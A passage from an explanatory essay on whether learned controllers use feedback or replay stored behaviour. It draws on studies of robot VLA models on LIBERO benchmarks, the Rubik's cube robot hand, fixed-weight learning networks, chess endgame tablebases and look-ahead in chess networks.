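Moving the object, as Zhou and colleagues did, makes both of the first two policies fail, so it can't distinguish them. Pushing the hand can, because only the second policy corrects for the push. These disturbance tests show that the second policy controls the position of the hand, but the task requires it to control the distance between hand and object.

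Evidence from real models suggests that they use some kind of feedback rather than playback. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built another extension of the benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus*, and found that success rates fell to almost zero when they replaced all the camera images with black frames. A recording would have continued as before, as the walking oscillators did when researchers broke a sensor. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the fixed camera and left the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts.

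LIBERO-Plus also changes the arm's starting pose, which is close to giving it a push. If a model commands movements relative to the current pose, replaying a recording would miss the object by roughly the size of the change. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, found that pi0.5 still succeeded in 75 to 85% of such attempts, depending on the suite. This is good evidence that the arm corrects its own position. The evidence would be weaker for a model that commands absolute positions, as X-VLA does according to *Beyond Behaviour* (2026), because the robot's inner controller would pull the arm back onto a recorded path, just as the quadruped's joint controllers followed the oscillators.

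### How an instruction can select a place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked what determines where the arm goes. They tested six VLAs on five tasks from the Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed, which is more informative than whether the task succeeded. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been. The sixth, pi0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

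The requested object's old location was also where the arm usually went in that scene, so this test could not show whether the scene or the instruction sent it there. Zhang and colleagues therefore left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT (a retrained and much more accurate OpenVLA), went to the location for the scene's original task, so the instruction barely affected them. The other three, all from the pi0 family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. For these models, the instruction selects a location from training rather than the object in the picture.

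Models differ in how much the words affect them. This helps with the puzzle about nonsense and paraphrase but does not settle it, because Zhou and colleagues' nonsense example lacks matching scores for each model.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved three objects by different distances and left their old places empty. These are the percentages of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the object:

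| Model | Moved less than 20 cm | 20 to 30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| pi0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| pi0.5 | 100 | 55 | 24 |

Both pi models respond to an object's actual position when it is close to its old position. Zhang and colleagues suggest that memory brings the arm to the old area, and that visual feedback at close range, especially from the wrist camera, then adjusts the grasp. If so, the arm uses feedback about the object, but only within a limited range. The six-row table for the one-number plant also worked near its entries and failed at -3.

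The most revealing test involved the internals of pi0.5. A network of this type splits its input into small pieces called tokens, and a mechanism called attention determines how much each token draws on the others. The instruction can affect the actions by two routes. It can first affect the image tokens, which then affect the actions, or it can affect the actions directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time and counted how often the arm reached a moved object. They used a stricter count than before, which left out cases where the object's new place was familiar from another task:

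| Condition | Reaches, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The object's position therefore does influence pi0.5's actions through the image, but the direct route usually has a stronger influence. With the direct route blocked, pi0.5 still reached successfully 199 times out of 200 on the original tasks. When every object is in its usual place, both routes lead to the same spot, so the conflict does not appear in training or on the standard benchmark.

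Without changing the weights, Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first route and removed the second one's effect whenever the network calculated its actions. On the Object suite with moved objects, reaches rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. A network that fails to reach a moved object may therefore still be able to reach it with the same frozen weights.

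### Action chunks and late corrections

VLAs usually produce several actions from each observation, a practice called action chunking. Kadam and Parsa trace it to an earlier robot-learning method called ACT and say it reduces compounding error, in which small mistakes lead the robot into situations that no demonstration covers. It also gives a large network more time for each calculation.

A model can predict more actions than the arm carries out. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, pi0.5 predicts ten actions, and the arm executes five before the model receives a new observation. The ten actions form a short recorded sequence, like a predictive controller's plan, but a predictive controller follows its plan for only one step.

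Suppose the robot executes s actions per observation at a rate of f actions per second, and an object moves just after the cameras record it. In a simulator that pauses while the network calculates, the first action that takes the move into account comes s/f seconds later. If the object moves at a random moment, the average delay is half that. On a real robot that stands still during each calculation of length τ, the longest delay is

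s/f + 2τ

because the robot has to finish calculating and executing the old chunk, then calculate a new one.

Sources disagree about the control rate in LIBERO. *Beyond Behaviour* runs its controller at 20 steps per second, while Higham and colleagues give 10. Executing five actions therefore means a delay of up to 0.25 seconds at the first rate or 0.5 seconds at the second. The SmolVLA model executes 50 actions by default, so its delay is up to 2.5 or 5 seconds. In a plant like the plasma model, where errors grow by 10% per step, an error grows to about 1.61 times its original size over five uncorrected steps and about 117 times over fifty.

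This delay can't explain the failures in LIBERO-PRO. The object is already in its new place when the network receives its first image, and it stays there for the whole episode, so even a slow correction would have time to take effect.

Chunking matters more when objects keep moving. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, used pi0.5 to pick cubes from a conveyor belt. At the belt's faster speed of 5 cm per second, a cube travels 3.75 cm while the robot executes 15 actions at 20 per second. Looking more often helped only one of two versions of the network. The version with less training did best with 5 actions per observation, and the one with more training did best with 15. The second version barely moved at the start of each chunk, so when it looked often, it kept receiving almost the same picture and repeating the same slow start.

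Li and colleagues found that short chunks of actions worked much better when the robot kept moving during each calculation. With ten actions per observation, robots that stopped to calculate succeeded in 20% of trials, while robots that kept moving succeeded in 60 to 75%. Each setting had only 15 to 20 trials per condition, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. A new observation helps only if it changes the action and the new action arrives in time to be useful.

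### Moving the object in mid-reach

Zhou and colleagues moved the objects before each episode began. A stricter test would move the object while the arm is reaching for it. A policy that chose its destination from the first picture and then followed a fixed path would pass the first test and fail the second. Adding a third test, in which the arm is pushed, would distinguish four kinds of policy: one that replays a recording, one that moves toward a remembered place, one that moves toward a place chosen at the start, and one that keeps using feedback about the object.

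Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the mid-reach test in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*. They tested FastWAM and ImageWAM, not the LIBERO-PRO models, in the RoboTwin simulator. FastWAM and ImageWAM are world-action models, which predict future images as well as actions. Both models had learned only from demonstrations with stationary objects.

The response gain is how far the predicted grasp shifts in the direction of the object's move, divided by how far the object moved. A gain of 1 means that the grasp follows the object exactly, and a gain of 0 means that it does not respond. On a roller-grasping task, ImageWAM's average gain fell from 0.885 at the start of the movement to 0.063 after 48 actions. If the object moved 10 cm, the predicted grasp would shift by almost 9 cm at the start and by about 6 mm after 48 actions.

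The response also faded on a task with two bottles. FastWAM and ImageWAM succeeded every time when the bottles stayed in place or when Park and colleagues moved them at the start. When Park and colleagues moved the bottles after 24 actions, before either gripper had touched anything, FastWAM succeeded 66.7% of the time and ImageWAM 72.9%.

These models fall somewhere between pure playback and steady feedback, since the object's position strongly affects the movement early in the reach but has less effect later. Park and colleagues attribute this to the training demonstrations. At the start of each one, the arm is in about the same pose, while the object may be anywhere. Halfway through, an arm stretched to the left always goes with an object on the left, so the pose alone is enough to predict the rest of the movement.

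Researchers in imitation learning have long known a simpler form of this problem, the copycat policy. A network that sees its own recent actions can imitate a demonstration well by repeating its last action. Suppose a driver brakes for 99 steps at a red light and releases the brake on the 100th. Repeating the previous action matches the driver at 98 of the 99 steps after the first, but a car that follows this rule never starts moving again. Its actions depend on observations and match the recorded data almost perfectly, but the traffic light has no effect on what the car does.

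Kadam and Parsa give a version of this problem as one reason most VLAs do not receive long histories. Policies trained on long histories can depend on cues that do not cause the correct action. But leaving out the history doesn't remove every such cue, because the arm's pose still shows what the arm has been doing.

More frequent observation barely helped Park and colleagues' models either. On a two-handed grasp of a moving object, FastWAM succeeded in 10% of trials when it received a new observation every 24 actions and in 13% when it received one every 8. The researchers then added a system that tracks the object, predicts where it will be at the moment of the grasp, and edits the camera image to show the object there and the arm back in its starting pose. The model plans from this edited image, and the system connects the plan to the arm's real position. Success rose to 83%, with the model's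 weights unchanged. The frozen network supplied the reaching skill, but much of the response to the object's motion came from the added system.

Tests with objects that change course would be harder still. *DynamicVLA* (2026) describes real-robot tasks in which a ball bounces off a box or a strip of tape. A robot could catch a steadily rolling can by predicting its path once, but it would have to look again after a bounce unless it could predict the bounce too.

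### How robust the models were in 2026

LIBERO-Plus is broader than LIBERO-PRO. According to *DIVA* (2026), it has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, which change the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of the objects. Fei and colleagues tested ten models on it in 2025. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

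| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm's starting pose changed | Lighting changed | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| pi0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |

Models have improved a lot since then. Higham and colleagues cite average success rates of 83.9% for VLANeXt and 85.7% for pi0.5, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a world-action model. The world-action model succeeded in 96.2% of attempts with a changed starting pose but only 60.9% with a moved camera.

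A robot arm can score well on LIBERO-Plus and still often fail to reach objects that have moved. The benchmark's layout changes include both extra objects and displaced targets, and Fei and colleagues found that displaced targets lowered success much more. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on both benchmarks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 72.6% of attempts with LIBERO-Plus's changed layouts and 9.4% with LIBERO-PRO's moved objects. For pi0.5, the rates were 85.8% and 31.7%. The highest average for moved objects in their comparison was 46.1%, from a method that requires extra training. The exact scores may change, because the experiments in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) used a corrected version of the LIBERO-PRO loading software.

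Success rates also don't measure how the arm succeeded. In October 2026, Higham and colleagues compared successful runs on the original and changed tasks. When the camera was moved, pi0.5 and VLANeXt completed about the same share of the Spatial tasks, 69.7% and 68.0%. But pi0.5's successful runs took 22.5% longer than those on the original tasks and involved 37.8% more opening and closing of the gripper, while VLANeXt's increases were only 4.2% and 2.5%.

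The extra movement would count as worse performance in a factory, but it may be evidence that the model uses feedback. In one of the pi0.5 runs, the arm dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate. An arm replaying a recording of a run without a drop would have carried on to the plate with an empty gripper. Higham and colleagues did not count such recoveries separately, and gripper movement is only a rough sign of them.

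## A robot hand whose frozen network adapts

A frozen network without memory always responds to the same observation in the same way, even if the system it controls has changed. With memory, it can respond differently after a change. In 2019, the AI company OpenAI used a frozen network with memory to control a robot hand holding a Rubik's cube, and the network adjusted to the physics of the cube and hand during each run.

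### The hand and its training

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used a standard program to work out the moves that solve the cube. These moves become a list of goals for the hand. Each goal is either a flip, which brings a different face to the top, or a rotation, which turns the top face by 90 degrees. The list resembles the table of targets in the TCV experiments, except that it advances only when the hand reaches the current goal.

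The network moves the fingers by selecting one of 11 adjustments for each of 20 joints, 12.5 times per second. Its inputs are the fingertip positions, the cube's position and orientation, and the current goal. It has almost 14 million parameters, and its memory is a layer of 1,024 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, a common type of recurrent unit.

The network trained entirely in simulation, for a total of about 13,000 simulated years. It received a reward for bringing the cube closer to the goal, another 5 points for reaching it, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. The researchers could not model a real cube accurately, so they varied friction, gravity, the cube's size, the delay before the motors respond, and dozens of other settings.

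A procedure called automatic domain randomization chose the ranges. It began with a single simulated world, then repeatedly fixed one setting at the edge of its range and counted how many goals the network reached in a row. It widened the range at that edge if the average over 240 runs was at least 20, and narrowed it if the average was 10 or less.

The network never received the values of these settings, but the best finger movements depended on them. Training therefore favored networks that gathered information about the physics early in a run and kept it in memory.

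### Trials on the real hand

For the main test, the researchers gave the hand a solved cube and a list of moves that scrambles it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The full scramble takes 43 goals, and a trial could continue up to 50. Each network had ten trials:

| Training | Average goals reached | Trials with at least half the scramble | Trials with the full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
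| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, best network | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Best network, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first four rows, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. In the last row, a separate vision network estimated them from camera images. The best network's trials ranged from 5 goals to 50, and one ended at 42, a single goal short of the full scramble.

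When the hand turned the wrong face of the cube, the best networks could usually turn it back and continue with the original goal. The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several flips and rotations under each condition, though they did not measure how much worse it did. These recoveries are evidence of feedback, but they don't show that the network adapted, since a memoryless policy can also correct a push.

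### Wiping the memory and changing the physics

Akkaya and colleagues looked for adaptation by running 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only flipped the cube, up to 50 times per trial. They interfered after the 10th and 30th flips, and recorded how long each flip took and how often the hand failed.

The average times include only trials that reached all 50 flips. If they had included every trial, those with difficult physics would have dropped out early, and the easier trials that remained would have made even a policy that never adapts seem to speed up. The failure rates have no such correction, so the times are better evidence of adaptation.

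In undisturbed trials, the average flip eventually took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. Some of that improvement came from the cube's position, because each trial began with the cube in a random pose. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- **The memory.** They reset the LSTM's activity and left the simulated world alone. Flips immediately became slower, then sped up again. The slowdown was much smaller than at the start of a trial, and the hand almost never dropped the cube, because it already had a good grip.
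- **The physics.** They drew new values for all the randomized settings and left the memory alone. Flips again slowed down and then recovered. Failures were more common than after a memory reset, probably because the network was still choosing movements that suited the old physics.
- **A joint.** They stopped one randomly chosen joint from moving. The failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, but the hand never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start. Those trials, in turn, never matched the ones with a working hand.

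The memory reset is the most informative of these tests because it helps distinguish adaptation from robustness. The robust controller that Landau and colleagues tested handled a changed plant without adapting. If the hand's network had relied only on the same kind of robustness, it would have had nothing useful in memory to lose. However, the network receives positions but not speeds, so the reset also erased any record of how the cube was moving. This could account for part of the slowdown, although a few new observations would restore that information.

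To examine what the memory contained, the researchers also trained a small separate network to predict from the LSTM's activity whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were little better than chance at the start of a run, but within seconds they were right over 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50 to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

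When the separate network had to choose among eight ranges of size, its uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2, like narrowing eight equally likely ranges to four. A successful guess shows that the information is present, but the hand's network might not use it. Together with the slowdown after a reset, though, this result is good evidence that the hand's network identifies some of the physics and adjusts its movements accordingly.

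### How memory can replace changing parameters

The one-number plant shows how a fixed rule can adapt. In the version x_{t+1} = x_t + b·u_t, a controller can keep halving the state after the actuator's strength b changes by resetting its gain to 0.5/b. It can estimate b from the effect of its last action:

b̂_t = (x_t - x_{t-1})/u_{t-1}

Here b̂ is the estimate of b. With a gain of 0.5/b̂, the control law becomes

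u_t = -0.5·x_t·u_{t-1}/(x_t - x_{t-1})

The only constant in this rule is 0.5. The rule requires storing only the last state and the last action. For the first action, when nothing has been stored yet, it uses b = 1.

Suppose b jumps from 1 to 5 just before the action at step 1. The table compares the fixed law u = -0.5x with the adaptive rule. In the last column, somebody also wipes the adaptive rule's memory before the action at step 3, so that it assumes b = 1 again:

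| Step | Fixed law | Adaptive rule | Adaptive rule, memory wiped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | -6 | -6 | -6 |
| 3 | 9 | -3 | -3 |
| 4 | -13.5 | -1.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 20.25 | -0.75 | 2.25 |
| 6 | -30.4 | -0.38 | 1.13 |

The adaptive rule makes one bad move after b changes and another after it loses its memory, recovering at the next step each time. The hand's flips followed a similar pattern, but the network took longer to recover because it had to infer far more from noisy observations.

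This rule is too crude for a real plant because it treats every disturbance as a change in b. If a push of +4 cancelled the first action of -4, the state would stay at 8 and the rule would divide by zero. Practical adaptive controllers combine evidence from many steps.

An engineer would normally call b̂ an adjustable parameter, but a recurrent network could store the same number as the activity of a unit and update it using frozen weights.

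### The fixed-weight learning theorem

Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that this works for most of the networks and learning algorithms in use at the time. Younger and Redd (2010), in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, state the theorem this way: any network that learns by changing its weights, together with its learning algorithm, has an equivalent network that can learn the same things without changing any weights.

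The idea is easiest to see by writing an ordinary learning network as two equations. Let s_t be its input, o_t its output, e_t the error in that output and w_t its weights:

o_t = F(w_t, s_t)

w_{t+1} = w_t + G(w_t, s_t, e_t)

F is the calculation the network performs, and G is the learning algorithm. F and G stay fixed while the weights w_t change, so a second, larger network can compute F and G with frozen weights of its own and hold w_t as activity. *Universal Approximation by Phase Series and Fixed-Weight Networks* (Cotter and Conwell, 1993) describes a related step, in which the changeable weights become inputs to the network. In the paper's example, this only doubled the number of neurons.

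The larger network has to be recurrent, even if the original was not. Learning means that the same input can produce a different output later. A network without recurrence has nowhere to keep w_t, so it always gives the same output for the same input. It can adapt only if something else stores the history and supplies it as part of the input, as happens when a language model adapts to the text in its context.

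The theorem requires that the learning algorithm be a fixed rule and that the network receive whatever information the algorithm uses, such as the error. The proof relies on universal approximation, the result that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a limited range of inputs. The match is therefore approximate, and it holds only while inputs and weights stay within that range. The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the frozen weights.

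Younger and Redd built small examples by training separate networks for the parts of backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, and wiring them together. One of these networks has 33 neurons and 56 connections. It can learn any of 14 logical functions of two inputs, such as AND or NOR, and learning took about 15 to 21 steps in their tests with short signals. They ran it partly on optical hardware, where light passes through a filter whose shades of gray act as the weights. They note that even 35 mm film could serve as the filter.

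### Fixed-weight networks in control

Control researchers, including Feldkamp and Puskorius, took up the idea in the 1990s. In *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks*, Tyukin, Prokhorov and van Leeuwen (2007) cite their work as evidence that recurrent networks with fixed weights can solve adaptive classification and control problems. They add that earlier authors had offered plausible explanations of why this works for ordinary recurrent networks, but no formal proof.

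Tyukin and colleagues proved that a recurrent network can solve one part of the problem, recognizing a signal. The network receives a noisy signal from one of several known families, each with an unknown parameter θ, and must identify the family and θ within a limited time. They describe a system that does this, then show that a recurrent network can imitate it. For each family, the system sweeps its estimate of θ back and forth across the possible values, at a speed that depends on the mismatch between the predicted signal and the real one. When the mismatch is small, the sweep almost stops, so the estimate stays near the right value for a long time.

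The proof requires the noise to be small, the signals to vary smoothly with θ, and different values of θ to produce noticeably different signals within a fixed time. The last requirement also limits adaptive controllers, which can't adjust to a difference that doesn't affect their observations. For example, the hand could not discover that a joint was broken until it tried to use that joint. The 2007 result does not cover choosing good actions once the parameter is known, which is the other half of adaptive control.

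Later experiments studied how long such learning lasts. Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, trained recurrent networks to produce waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20 time units, then froze all the weights. They then gave each network the error between its output and a wave with a new period. The network matched the new wave and continued to produce it after the error signal stopped. This worked for periods between the trained ones and slightly outside their range. After the error signal stopped, the researchers held one of the network's outputs constant to mark which wave it should produce, so the memory was not entirely self-sustaining.

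Capone and Falorsi (2024), in *Adaptive Behavior with Stable Synapses*, brought the approach to a simulated robot. Their system stores what they call virtual weights in the activity of one network, and a second network uses them to calculate the output. In the simplest case, the two networks approximate

y = z·w and τ·dw/dt = z·e

where z is a set of features of the input, w the virtual weights, e the error and τ a constant that sets the speed of learning. This is a standard learning rule, but w is activity, and the real connections stay fixed. The researchers trained the networks on records of an ordinary learning algorithm at work, then tested them on new tasks. With this design, a simulated four-legged "ant" adapted its behavior in a navigation task.

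Both designs were built to adapt. In the Rubik's cube hand, by contrast, nobody specified an update rule or which properties of the cube the network should estimate, and training produced whatever rule the network uses.

### A table of histories

A critic might reply that the hand's network is still a lookup table, but one that lists an action for each history of observations rather than for each single observation.

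It is true that such a table exists in principle. Write m_t for the contents of the memory. A frozen network with memory consists of two fixed functions, one that chooses the action and one that updates the memory:

u_t = π(y_t, m_t)

m_{t+1} = μ(m_t, y_t)

Once the starting memory m_0 is fixed, the observations determine everything else. The action at step 2, for example, is π(y_2, μ(μ(m_0, y_0), y_1)), which depends only on y_0, y_1 and y_2. If the network's actions are partly random, the table can list their probabilities instead, and each history must also include the actions taken so far.

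With 10 possible observations at each step, the table would need 10^20 entries for the 20th step alone, one for each possible history. In the real trials, the hand had up to 1,600 steps to reach a single goal. Even if its sensors could report only 10 different situations, that would allow 10^1600 histories. The network's 14 million parameters are far too few to store them one by one.

A table with memory can be much smaller than the Brute, whose rows were whole histories, because the memory summarizes the past. If there are 10 possible memory values and 10 possible observations, a table with 100 rows can list an action and a new memory value for each combination, and it works for any number of steps. It can represent only policies that need no more than 10 memory values to summarize the past, but some of these policies adapt.

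The objection has a bigger problem than the size of the table. An adaptive controller with a fixed update rule is also a fixed function of its history. The adaptive rule for the one-number plant fits on one line, and anyone could tabulate its action for every combination of x_t, x_{t-1} and u_{t-1}. If that meant the rule did not adapt, standard adaptive controllers would not adapt either.

The same would be true of learning by changing weights. The program that trained the hand's network followed a fixed procedure, so the weights at each stage depended only on the starting weights, the data and the random numbers it drew. In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, Cotter and Conwell (1991) point out more generally that a learning algorithm is equivalent to a dynamic system whose equations have fixed coefficients.

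Engineers need a word for the difference between the fixed law, which sent the one-number plant to -30.4, and the adaptive rule, which brought it back toward 0. They would still need one if a critic, who could accept all this, concluded that nothing governed by fixed rules adapts.

A more moderate critic might reserve "adaptive" for controllers whose parameters change. By that definition the hand's network is not adaptive, though for a reason unrelated to lookup tables. The two kinds of adjustment do differ in practice, because the hand's memory starts each trial with no useful information about the cube and the network has to adjust again, whereas changes to weights normally last.

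A system that adapts may still be unable to cope with some changes. The rule for the one-number plant can cope with a change in b because its designer allowed for one, but it can't cope with a steady push. The hand's training varied motor strength and joint range, and the published list of variations does not include a joint that cannot move at all. The network still partly adjusted to such a joint.

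## Chess tables, a chess network and an imagined table of every conversation

Nobody could build a table of every history the robot hand might encounter, but complete tables exist for the last stage of a chess game, and anyone can look up positions in them online.

### Endgame tables

An endgame tablebase lists every legal chess position with a small number of pieces, along with the result if both sides play perfectly. To choose a move, a program looks up the position each legal move would lead to and picks the move with the best result for its side.

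Programmers build these tables backward from the end of the game. A much smaller game shows how. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one or two counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, either move leaves the opponent one or two, so the player to move loses. With four or five left, the player to move can leave three and win. Continuing like this gives a table:

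| Counters left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the player to move | win | win | loss | win | win | loss | win |
| Counters to take | 1 | 2 | either | 1 | 2 | either | 1 |

For chess, the program starts from every possible checkmate. It marks the positions from which a player can give checkmate at once, then the positions in which every legal move leads to one of those, and so on. When it can't mark any more, the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the smaller tables first. Promotions add more work, because a pawn that reaches the far end of the board can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. According to *Op1*, the chess site Lichess' announcement of a partial eight-piece table, solving one ending with four pawns requires 175 eight-piece endings. If the program considered only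 promotions to a queen, it would need just 8, but some of its results would be wrong.

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free table of all seven-piece positions in 2018, after five months of computing. Revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the table covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. Recording an unpredictable yes or no for each position would take a full bit. The table is smaller because its compression exploits patterns in the results.

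There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions with eight pieces, roughly 90 times as many as with seven. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports that Lichess announced its partial eight-piece table in February 2026. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, so the program can ignore most of the other eight-piece endings. The table takes up 63 tebibytes and covers only 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but those positions make up about half of the eight-piece endings in real games. Lichess does not expect a full eight-piece table any time soon. A game starts with 32 pieces, and most positions with eight or more are in no table.

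Within its range, though, the seven-piece table has no gaps. A legal move never adds a piece, so it always leads to another listed position. The exact-match table for the one-number plant failed when a push moved the state off its list, but no move by the opponent can take the game off the chess table's list.

In control terms, the plant is the board and the opponent, and the opponent's moves are disturbances. From a winning position, a program using the table wins whatever the opponent does, so the result passes the disturbance test. A recording of one perfect game would fail that test. From a losing position, even a complete table cannot force a win.

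A player who knows only which moves keep a win could choose such moves forever without finishing the game. Tablebases therefore also store a distance, such as the number of moves to the next winning capture or promotion. *Tablebase revelations* mentions a position in the new table that takes 584 moves to win, if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

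### A network that plays without search

Chess programs usually search when a position is not in the tables, trying out moves, the opponent's replies and further moves before choosing. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a neural network could play without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading search program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates for about 530 million positions, and would have taken around 8,864 days without parallel computing.

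They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The largest is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It receives a position and one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. The playing program runs the network on every legal move, usually about 30, and plays the one with the highest expected value:

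a = argmax Q(s, a)

where s is the position and Q(s, a) is the network's estimate for move a. The collision-avoidance system used the same rule, except that it looked up its scores in a table.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the networks with other programs in a tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found the whole sequence of moves:

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
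|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | no | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | no | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | no | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

In fast games on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games that a program would keep playing, the two groups rarely play each other, and programs may be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

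Memorized positions cannot explain these results. In an ordinary test set, 14.7% of positions were also in the training data, mostly from the first few moves of a game. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were. Even if the network solved all 133 or so puzzles whose starting positions were in the training data, it must also have solved about 95.3% of the rest.

Search contributed to the Lichess ratings. Ruoss and colleagues labeled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network cannot distinguish a quick win from a slow one. It also carries no plan from one move to the next. As a result, it sometimes failed to make progress in winning positions, a problem that the distances in a tablebase prevent. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, the researchers checked those moves with Stockfish and played the one it ranked highest. They also added a check for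 draws by repetition, because the network's input does not include earlier positions.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a similar network on much stranger boards. They trained it to choose a move directly and left out all positions that can arise only after a promotion. Nothing in the program prevented illegal moves:

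| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than a side starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Lone black king against up to 4 rooks and 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

On unfamiliar boards, the network played legal moves much more reliably than it found Stockfish's preferred move. But matching Stockfish is a rough measure of quality when a position has many good moves. On the shuffled starting positions, 88.8% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's top ten, compared with 94.2% on ordinary positions. On the boards full of knights, the figure was only 13.8%, though with so many extra pieces a low-ranked move may still win.

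Ruoss and colleagues' network also played worse in full games of Chess960 than in ordinary games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) says that the network falls closer to amateur level in Chess960, but it gives the network's normal rating as 2,750, which matches neither of the Lichess ratings that Ruoss and colleagues reported.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

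A network without a search program attached might still work out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela Chess Zero's move-choosing network, with Leela's search turned off. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers. Each layer has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a future move in the numbers for the squares it involves.

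Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, the numbers for h4 should affect its choice even though no piece moves there until later.

The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and again on a slightly altered board. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. In layer 10, copying the numbers for the third move's square (the rook's h4, in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only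 0.55 on average.

They also found a part of layer 12 that often passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in this pathway to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe trained on the network's activity predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network.

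The interventions are better evidence than the probe, because changing the information about future moves changed the network's preference for the first move. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, and examined only one line of play in each. They suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' network might look ahead too, because it is similar in design and strength, but they did not test it.

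In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that later moves in the sequence also affected the network's choice, up to the seventh move, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. The effects varied greatly with the type of position. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares for one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it represents more than one possibility. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the network's reasoning as parallel.

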